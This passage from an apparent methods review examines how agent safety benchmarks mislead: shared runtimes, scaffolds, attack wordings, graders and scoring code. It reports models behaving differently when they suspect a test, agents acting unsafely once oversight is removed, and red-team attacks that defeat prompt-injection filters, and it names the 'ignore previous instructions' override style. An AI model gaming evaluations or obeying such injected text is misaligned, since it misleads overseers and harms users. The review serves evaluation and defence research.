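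The move to Inspect changed the scaffold as well as the runtime. METR suspects that the two models were sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's suited them slightly better. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found no pattern among the outliers. It concluded that the new software explained a small share of the revisions to its published estimates and that most came from changes to the tasks and from chance. A check on the new suite of 228 tasks supports this conclusion, since o3 no longer did worse under Inspect. Its horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

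These results concern capability. METR did not measure how often a model obeys a hostile note, and that rate could differ between the two runtimes even if the model completes equally long tasks on both.

### AgentDojo before and after

AgentDojo does measure that. The table sets its original results beside those from the Inspect version.

| | Original | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: attack success rate | 47.69% | 31.4% |
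| GPT-4o: user tasks solved under attack | 50.08% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attack success rate | 7.31% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: user tasks solved under attack | 77.27% | 71.9% |

The drop for GPT-4o is more than six times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it. Claude's increase is well within the range of chance. GPT-4o did its job about equally well in both versions, so a tester who looked only at completed tasks would have thought the move had gone smoothly.

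The software is one of several differences between the original AgentDojo result and the Inspect run. The Inspect version uses version 1.2.1 of every task and leaves out AgentDojo's example defenses. The original GPT-4o result from Debenedetti and colleagues dates from June 2024, a year before the Inspect run. The most important difference may be the eight attacker goals added to the office suite.

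GPT-4o's published rate of 47.69% corresponds to 300 successful attacks in 629 cases. The eight new goals, each paired with 40 user tasks, add 320 cases. If GPT-4o had behaved exactly as before on the old cases and every attack in the new ones had failed, the attack success rate would have been 300 out of 949, or 31.6%. This rough estimate is almost exactly the Inspect figure, so the new goals could account for the whole drop.

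Claude's results make that explanation less convincing. Its original rate corresponds to 46 successes, and if all the new attacks had failed, the rate would have fallen to 4.8% instead of rising to 8.5%. For the explanation to hold, some of the new attacks must have worked on Claude, which resisted most of the old ones, while almost none worked on GPT-4o. That is possible, since stealing data in bulk takes some skill and Claude was the more capable model. But a change in the software could also have raised one model's rate and lowered the other's.

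A tester could settle this fairly easily. The Inspect version has a setting for selecting individual attacker goals, so running GPT-4o on only the original goals would remove the biggest difference in the tasks. Until someone does this, the 16-point drop shows that two tests with the same name can give different results, but it does not measure the effect of the runtime.

### One model in five agent programs

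The largest comparison of this kind is *ShellBench*, by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026). It has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges, each set in a folder of files that include outdated and conflicting records. A November preprint covered 12 models, and a December revision covers 19, with 84,600 attempts. All but one of the models ran in five agent programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi), each with its own prompts, tools and runtime. An attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion. One safety criterion forbids advising the user to pay the same freight bill twice.

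Overall, the model affected pass rates far more than the program it ran in. Among models running in the same program, the median gap between the best and worst pass rates was 47.9 points. When one model ran in different programs, the median gap was 8.3 points. Among the five best models, however, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between programs. Koc and colleagues caution against generalizing from this, because selecting models for their high scores narrows the range between them. But people who choose an agent often choose among the best models, and for them the program may matter as much as the model.

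Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports similar figures for programming. Changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The software had less influence on safety. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of ShellBench attempts, and the average for each program ranged from 16.1% (Codex) to 18.1% (Claude Code). Applying the earlier calculation to the published safety failure rates gives a median gap of 18.6 percentage points between models and 3.0 between programs.

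One of the exceptions, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, failed a safety criterion in 10.3% of attempts in Pi and Codex but in 26.0% in Claude Code. In 18.9% of its Claude Code attempts it failed every criterion of either kind, probably because there was no finished work to grade. Without those attempts, its failure rate in Claude Code would be about 9%, the lowest of the five. Koc and colleagues could not determine whether the agent, the program or the infrastructure caused the failures.

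ShellBench counts missing work against an agent's safety, whereas AgentDojo counts an agent that produces nothing as having resisted the attack. The same crash could therefore make a model look dangerous on ShellBench and safe on AgentDojo, so a shared software fault can cause two benchmarks to disagree.

### Memory limits

Software can affect results even when the prompts and tools are identical. Staff at Anthropic noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that their system shut down an agent's container, the isolated environment the agent works in, as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's software allowed brief overruns.

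They then ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Preventing crashes explains only part of the rise. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer but success did not improve significantly, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use methods that had previously been impossible. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data analysis software, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves, which takes much less memory, so they have an advantage only when the limit is strict.

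The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being skeptical of leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. This study also measured capability, not safety.

### A scaffold that lost the answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) traced a change in safety scores to a particular step in the software. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and they test answers rather than actions.

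Two of the scaffolds gave overall results within 2 points of direct answers. One was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the other had a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call, and combines the replies. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The separate calls then answered an open-ended question, and a final call had to turn their replies into one of the options. Running the three benchmarks through the same scaffold was enough for this fault to affect all of them, whether or not their developers shared any code.

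The effect also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across the whole experiment, scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while benchmark choice explained 15.1%. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that the software is harmless for any particular model.

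### What benchmarks on one runtime have in common

If software affects results, benchmarks that run on the same software share that effect. Epoch AI found a simple example when it sent requests for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS through the service OpenRouter to Amazon's servers. The setting for how much the model should reason did not arrive correctly, and the model performed equally well at all three levels. Every benchmark that used this route would have had the same wrong setting, whatever its tasks.

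The formula for the effective number of tests shows how much such sharing can cost. Suppose ten benchmarks estimate the same attack success rate. The runtime introduces an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, which all ten share, and each benchmark has a separate error of its own with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between the errors of any two benchmarks is then

r = 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36.

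At that correlation, the ten benchmarks provide as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and adding more benchmarks on the same runtime could not raise that figure above 2.8. Moving five of the ten to another runtime, with an error of the same size but independent of the first, would raise it to 4.1. The 3 and 4 points are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real values for most agent safety benchmarks.

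Comparisons between models are less vulnerable, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. A common runtime therefore makes scores more comparable without making them more accurate. But a developer that has promised not to release a model above a certain attack success rate needs an accurate score.

Even the comparison fails if the software suits some models better than others, as map-reduce did. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how much this matters. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models, so that 1 is perfect. Let V be the variance of those lasting differences, and let W be the variance of the advantages that particular scaffolds give to particular models. With k scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks and benchmarks, their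 formula for reliability reduces to

V / (V + W/k).

Adding tasks averages out the effect of which tasks a tester happened to choose, and adding benchmarks averages out strengths that a model has on only one of them, but neither reduces W. If W is half of V, the reliability of a ranking from a single scaffold cannot exceed 0.67, however many benchmarks it uses. With three scaffolds, the limit is 0.86.

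Hardy and colleagues applied the method to nine capability benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds match on the same tasks. This agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests scientific programming. The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible values range from 0.004 to 0.577.

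Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold. A company that has already chosen its scaffold can test candidate models in it, and any advantage the scaffold gives one model is then a real advantage. *ShellBench* and *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which scores the safety of the software around the model, suit this purpose. But results from one scaffold are weak evidence about how the same model will behave in another.

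Before METR switched from Vivaria to Inspect, a discrepancy between its results and those of Inspect's users could reveal a fault in either runtime. Now that METR and Apollo both use Inspect, their results are easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could affect both without causing any disagreement. Comparison with Singapore's separate pipeline can still reveal such a fault, at least on the twelve scenarios it shares with Korea.

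## What happens when the attack or the appearance of the test changes

Benchmarks that share no software can still share the wording of their attacks or look artificial in the same way. A tester can measure how much either affects the results by changing it and keeping the rest of the test the same. Researchers have done this several times with attack wording, and the results often changed substantially. The evidence on appearance is harder to interpret.

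### One filter on four benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested a simple defense against prompt injection. They put a second language model between the agent and its tools. This filter reads the user's request and the tool's output, and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction before passing the output on. The team used the same filter prompt on the benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and tau-bench. Agent Security Bench has agents choose tools for two-step tasks. Tau-bench simulates customer service and has no attacks of its own, so the team added some that try to steal data. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-4o as the agent.

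| Benchmark | No defense | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.69% | 0% |
| tau-bench | 56.09% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 8.30% | 0.30% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.75% | 16.33% |

The paper's abstract claims "perfect security" on all four, which the last row contradicts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench are harmless, so the filter leaves them alone, but the benchmark counts any call to them as a successful attack. If so, at least part of the 16.33% is due to a fault in the benchmark.

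Without attacks, the filter modestly lowered the share of AgentDojo's tasks that GPT-4o solved, from 83% to 74%. Under attack, it raised the share from 50% to 69%. The team looked at nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the filter, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the filter.

### Faults in the tests

The team also found faults in three of the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill. This probably explains the earlier run in which the agent had to ask whom to pay. One check in the Slack suite requires the recipient's inbox to gain exactly one message, so an agent fails if it sends a second message after the right one. After the team corrected such faults, an undefended GPT-4o solved 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

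Agent Security Bench had a much larger fault. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to whatever tools the agent picks. When the team instead let the agent choose from a list that included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate without any defense fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Correcting the benchmark lowered the rate further than the filter had. The benchmark's measure of usefulness was also easy to satisfy, since a Llama model got a perfect score by calling every available tool.

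InjecAgent does not measure usefulness, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using scores from it or from Agent Security Bench. They released corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

### Why four passes are close to one

Most attacks in these benchmarks are explicit commands in a fixed style. AgentDojo uses an "important message", InjecAgent uses an order to ignore previous instructions, and Agent Security Bench combines several stock phrases. A filter that removes them all may recognize hostile instructions in general, or only commands in this style.

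Suppose a tester considers the two explanations equally likely, and each predicts a 95% chance of passing any one of the benchmarks. The probability of four passes is then 0.95^4, or 81%, under either explanation, so the tester should still consider the explanations equally likely. In Schupbach's terms, the four benchmarks cannot rule out the rival explanation.

The four passes do provide some separate evidence about environments, because the benchmarks differ in their tools, subjects and task length. They show that the filter works in varied settings without adjustment, but they amount to roughly a single result about attacks.

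To separate the explanations, the team kept AgentDojo's Slack suite and changed the attacks. They began with a standard wording. Where it failed, they tried seven new wordings, and where those failed, they used a language model that adapted its attacks to the defense over ten rounds. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added to the attack success rate for the team's filter and PromptArmor, an earlier filter.

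| Filter | Standard wording | New wordings | Adapted attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's filter | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5% |

PromptArmor's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Some of the increase comes from giving the attacker more attempts. But the new wordings got past PromptArmor far more often than past the team's filter, even though the two had scored almost equally well on the standard benchmark.

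### The US government's exercise

CAISI had published a similar experiment in January 2025, on a model without an added defense. Its staff chose the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks. With UK AISI staff, they developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the office suite and tested the attacks on held-out tasks. The strongest standard attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

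The results on held-out tasks show that the new attacks did not depend on the specific tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in the banking, Slack and travel suites, which the attackers had not used during development. A tester who ran only the standard attacks would have missed the weakness, even after testing all four suites.

The 81% applies to one model that skilled people set out to attack. It estimates what a determined attacker could do to that model, and other models might do better or worse. The 11% was also correct, but it measured only how the model responds to the standard wordings.

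### Defenses that did well on AgentDojo

Researchers often test a new defense only on AgentDojo. For example, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes a defense that extracts from each tool output only the data the agent needs, in the format it expects. The paper reports average attack success rates below 1% on AgentDojo with three standard attack wordings. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

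*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten other defenses against such an attacker. The attacker is automated, has no access to the model or the defense, and learns only how often its attempts succeed. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defenses, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defense | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
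| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three defenses try to detect hostile text, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent may do, using a plan based on the user's request. Such restrictions generally held up better. Two other defenses, CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of data came from, so rewording an attack does not help the attacker if the defense's rules are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

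Ma and colleagues also found that the risk depends on how much the user's request leaves open. With no defense, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail, as in the bill task, and 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Benchmarks made up mostly of precise requests would therefore all understate the risk to people who delegate more.

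*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) changed the tasks but kept AgentDojo's "important message" as the default attack. Its 60 user tasks, about shopping, software projects and daily life, yield 560 attacked cases. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes AgentDyn as an extension of AgentDojo's framework, so the two benchmarks are also related in their software.

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. The benchmark's documents and messages also contain few legitimate instructions from third parties. A defense can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every outside instruction. In AgentDyn, every task requires a change of plan and contains at least one helpful instruction, such as an online shop asking the customer to enter a one-time password from an email.

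GPT-4o solved 53% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defense or an attack. It solved 10% with PIGuard, 8% with a defense called Tool Filter and none with CaMeL. By comparison, *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that GPT-4o solved 73% of AgentDojo's tasks with Tool Filter and 54% with CaMeL. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDyn either, but a defense is of little use if the agent can't complete any tasks with it.

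Security also got worse in one case. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn. The attack wording was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks and their environment or from the test settings. One such setting was an instruction to finish the work without asking the user for confirmation. Li, Wen and colleagues added it because agents often stopped to ask, but in a real product those pauses might have prevented some attacks.

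These results do not prove that anyone tuned a defense to AgentDojo. A defense can suit AgentDojo's tasks by accident, and its score would be just as misleading.

### Telling a test from real use

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. To measure this recognition, researchers show models records of tests and of real use and ask which is which. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

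Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 such records, about a third of which showed agents at work. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. In an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 overall but 0.95 on agent tasks. Humans in that study scored 0.996 on agent tasks and 0.81 on chats, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Both people and models apparently recognize agent tests more easily than test questions in a chat.

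These figures measure what models can do when asked, and models may notice less on their own. Some of the apparent recognition may also be a response to style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models that seemed to recognize tests were only recognizing the usual layout of benchmark questions. When the team put real requests into that layout and test questions into a casual one, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

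### Whether recognition makes agents safer

If models behave better when they recognize a test, every benchmark with a recognizable format will make them look safer than they are. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, indicates how large this error could be. The models' written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous episodes where the model answered once, and in 6% of those where it kept acting and observing the results. Most of the episodes showing suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and 39% of the others.

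If suspicion caused this difference, and a benchmark's format made the model suspicious in half of its runs, the benchmark would report an unsafe rate of 31.5% for a model whose rate in real use was 39%. Ten benchmarks with the same format would each be about 7.5 points too low, and so would their average.

But the comparison does not show that suspicion was the cause, because an obvious hazard could make a model both suspicious and careful. *SayDo* also found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer. It then decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

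Experiments that change how a model interprets its situation give better evidence of cause, though most of them use chat requests instead of agent tasks. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer. It fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real, which should not happen if models behave well only under observation. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

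Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more, as expected if recognizing tests had been improving its behavior. But *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used a similar method on open-weight models and found that the effect on safety varied by model.

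The direction of the error may depend on what the model infers about the test's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities rather than its safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) raises the same concern about coding agents, which may take more risks if they infer that they are being graded on finishing the job. Benchmarks with the same format would still tend to err in the same direction for a given model, but a format that looks like a test of skill could make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

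The evidence on how much test awareness affects behavior is mixed. According to Bharadwaj, work by the company Goodfire and UK AISI found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites two other recent papers. Judging by their titles, one found that awareness has a limited effect on behavior, and the other found that models score safer when they know how evaluations are designed.

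Testers also cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test questions from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers to test questions contained even a weak sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers these would be. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicions that it was being tested.

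Making tests more realistic should help, but it isn't clear which details matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied the environments of Claude 4.5 models and found that richer background detail had a modest effect on awareness in only two of the models. Adding more invented emails to a simulated inbox may therefore do little to reduce awareness if the request itself is odd.

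Some changes to a scenario can affect how safely agents behave without making the scenario more or less realistic. *AURA-Eval* (2026) removed human oversight from scenarios that agents had handled safely, and the agents then behaved unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. In one scenario, the user gave advance authorization to share customers' personal data and then became unavailable. Benchmarks that always keep a user available would all miss this behavior, even if no model recognized them as tests.

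### Training on public attack wordings

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on published attacks. If it has learned to ignore the "important message", it will do so in a real inbox too, so its score is accurate for that wording but is weak evidence of how it handles other wordings. By contrast, a model that behaves well only because it has recognized the test might obey the same message in real use.

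A tester can try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If new wordings succeed in an unchanged environment, the model had probably learned to resist the old ones specifically. If the old wording succeeds in a more realistic environment, the model more likely resisted it before because it recognized the test. CAISI changed the attack but kept the same simulated office, so recognizing the office cannot explain why one attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the other in 81%. The model could still have recognized the test from the old wording.

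Li, Wen and colleagues think many newer models have "likely been trained on" common attack wordings, so they focus on older models. Their results give this view only limited support. On AgentDyn, the common "important message" attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 5.0% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. New attacks the team wrote for its scenarios did only slightly better, at 5.6% and 3.0%. If the models had learned only the old wording, a good new attack should have succeeded much more often. Either the models resist attacks more generally, or the new attacks were weak, which the team considers likely.

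Bhagwatkar and colleagues checked whether their filter could have learned AgentDojo in training. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before AgentDojo came out in June 2024, so the model cannot have memorized the benchmark. But it could still have learned the style of attack, because by 2022 researchers had already described attacks that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions.

Keeping some test cases private, as Andriushchenko and colleagues do with AgentHarm, prevents models from memorizing those cases, but models can still learn the format if the private cases look like the public ones. A private set of prompt injection tests would also need private wordings.

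### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attacks are still useful. A developer can rerun them after every update to check whether an old weakness has come back, which is called regression testing. They also put every model or defense through the same test. An adapted attack is different for each defense, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how well the attacker did. Ma and colleagues point out that the strongest published attacks, which raised success rates above 90% against many defenses, often relied on human attackers, whose work other teams cannot reproduce.

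A newer attack isn't always stronger. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* sometimes did worse than the standard attack against weak defenses, because it had to produce wordings that differed from the existing ones. High success rates for fixed attacks are also informative. With a filter called PromptGuard2 protecting GPT-4o, the old "important message" attack still succeeded in 27% of AgentDyn cases, which is enough to show that the filter is inadequate there.

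A low score is harder to interpret. With no defense at all, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of the cases Ma and colleagues ran, so any defense added to that model would appear to work almost perfectly. Researchers can use fixed attacks to compare defenses only while those attacks still succeed against the undefended model. Publishing the undefended rate next to the defended one would let readers check whether they do.

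## Errors that enter through shared graders, scoring code and simulated users

New attacks and a realistic environment are of little use if the benchmark scores the runs wrongly. Many benchmarks use a language model for part of the scoring, and different teams often choose models from the same few companies. AgentHarm and OpenAgentSafety, for example, both use graders from OpenAI.

### What an AI grader sees

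An AI grader is given the agent's task, some record of the run and a question about it, and returns a verdict. In ShellBench, the question is whether one short statement about the agent's work is true. Koc and colleagues had people answer a sample of these questions without seeing the grader's verdicts. On the 278 questions with an agreed human answer, the grader matched that answer 89.9% of the time. On safety, people confirmed 81 of the grader's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so its passes were much more reliable than its fails.

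A grader can only detect what its input shows. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because the request and reply were identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these four kinds and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

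Benchmarks that show the grader only the final reply would therefore all miss a case like the 10.99 transfer in AgentDojo's bank, after which the agent answered the user's question correctly. Graders can still make mistakes when they see the full record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared graders from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek with human judgments of coding agents. The graders did well on narrow checks, such as those on reading files, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout, which required tracking every action in a long log.

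If several benchmarks use the same grader, any kind of run that it consistently misjudges will be scored wrongly in all of them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a way to repair the safety of modified open-weight models, used the same three graders for all fifteen of its benchmarks. Any two of the graders gave the same label only 36% to 53% of the time, so a different choice of graders could have changed all fifteen results.

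### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using a different grader for each benchmark helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this with answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

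| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

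Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that are right appear to share an error. The measure can't be applied directly to graders, because if they can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", two graders that are wrong about the same run always give the same answer. The important measure for graders is how often they are wrong about the same runs.

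Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that answers this. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

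A value of 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The team's own version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

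They also had nine models grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It underrates stronger models because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

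Both studies used exam questions. A grader of agent runs mostly checks a record of what happened instead of solving the problem itself, so its mistakes may depend less on what it would have done in the agent's place.

### Shared mistakes on agent runs

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested graders on 931 runs by phone agents that people had labeled as successes or failures. They ran five grading methods from four existing benchmarks on the same model. At least four of the five methods misjudged the same run in 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and in 78 cases with a Qwen model. If the methods had erred independently at the same rates, there would have been about 3 and 4 such cases, respectively. Benchmarks with separately designed grading methods can therefore misjudge the same runs if they use the same model for grading.

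Changing the model helped, but unevenly. GPT-5-mini's 48 shared errors were mostly successes that it rejected, while Qwen's 78 were mostly failures that it accepted. Only 22 runs were in both sets, but that is still more than the 4 or so expected by chance. Accepting a failure is the more worrying error for safety. Of the 18 failed runs in GPT-5-mini's set, 17 were also in Qwen's, so checking GPT-5-mini's grades with Qwen would have exposed at most one of them. Checking Qwen's grades with GPT-5-mini could have exposed up to 54 of the 71 failures in Qwen's set.

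Their results don't show the favoritism that Goel and colleagues found. The GPT-5-mini graders were not significantly more lenient toward failed runs by an agent built on GPT-5-mini, and the Qwen graders were harsher on agents from their own family.

A model's name is also a poor guide to which other models make the same mistakes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had graders identify the step where a run went wrong. GPT-6 Luna agreed with GPT-5.5 on 24 of 57 runs but with GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14. Agreement depended on whether a grader tended to place the mistake early or late.

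A shared grader may also become less reliable as agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three AI graders' verdicts on coding agents with the results of software tests. On the same tasks, the graders accepted more failed work from stronger agents than from weaker ones. If the same is true of safety, every benchmark that uses such a grader would increasingly overrate new agents, and their results would seem to confirm one another.

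### Three graders and a majority vote

Some teams use several graders and go with the majority. Suppose three graders each misjudge 20% of runs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do, which has probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Voting removes almost half of the errors. Now suppose that on 39% of runs the three behave like a single grader, and on the rest they err independently. Each still misjudges 20% of runs, but the errors of any two graders now have a correlation of 0.39. The majority is wrong with probability

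0.39 × 0.2 + 0.61 × 0.104 = 0.141.

In the correlated case, majority voting removes less than a third of the errors. Correlation reduces the value of a unanimous verdict even more, because all three graders are wrong together on 8.3% of runs, compared with 0.8% if their errors are independent. As with joint misses, the correlation between pairs does not fully determine the majority's error rate. At a correlation of 0.39, that rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so in the worst case three graders do worse than one.

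The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts the other. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent graders by the formula for the effective number of tests. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people read in different ways and took the majority of 100 human answers as correct. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings, and graders might share fewer mistakes on runs with clear facts.

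*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) ran one grader repeatedly and took a vote, which removes only the random part of the grader's error. That can be enough if the questions are specific. In this case the grader had a list of goals to check for each task, and its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts.

### Credit for doing nothing

Scoring code can be wrong even without an AI grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two main conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and a passing score should mean that it completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated the first condition and seven the second.

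The clearest case is tau-bench, the customer service simulation. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database alone, so the scoring code passes any run that changes nothing. As in AgentDojo, the code can't distinguish a broken agent from one that behaves safely. An agent that sends only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. The same fault affects only 6% of the retail tasks.

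The fault remains in the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025). *Veritas* (2026) ran known good and bad solutions through *τ²-Bench*'s scoring code and found tasks on which an agent that does nothing still passes the database check.

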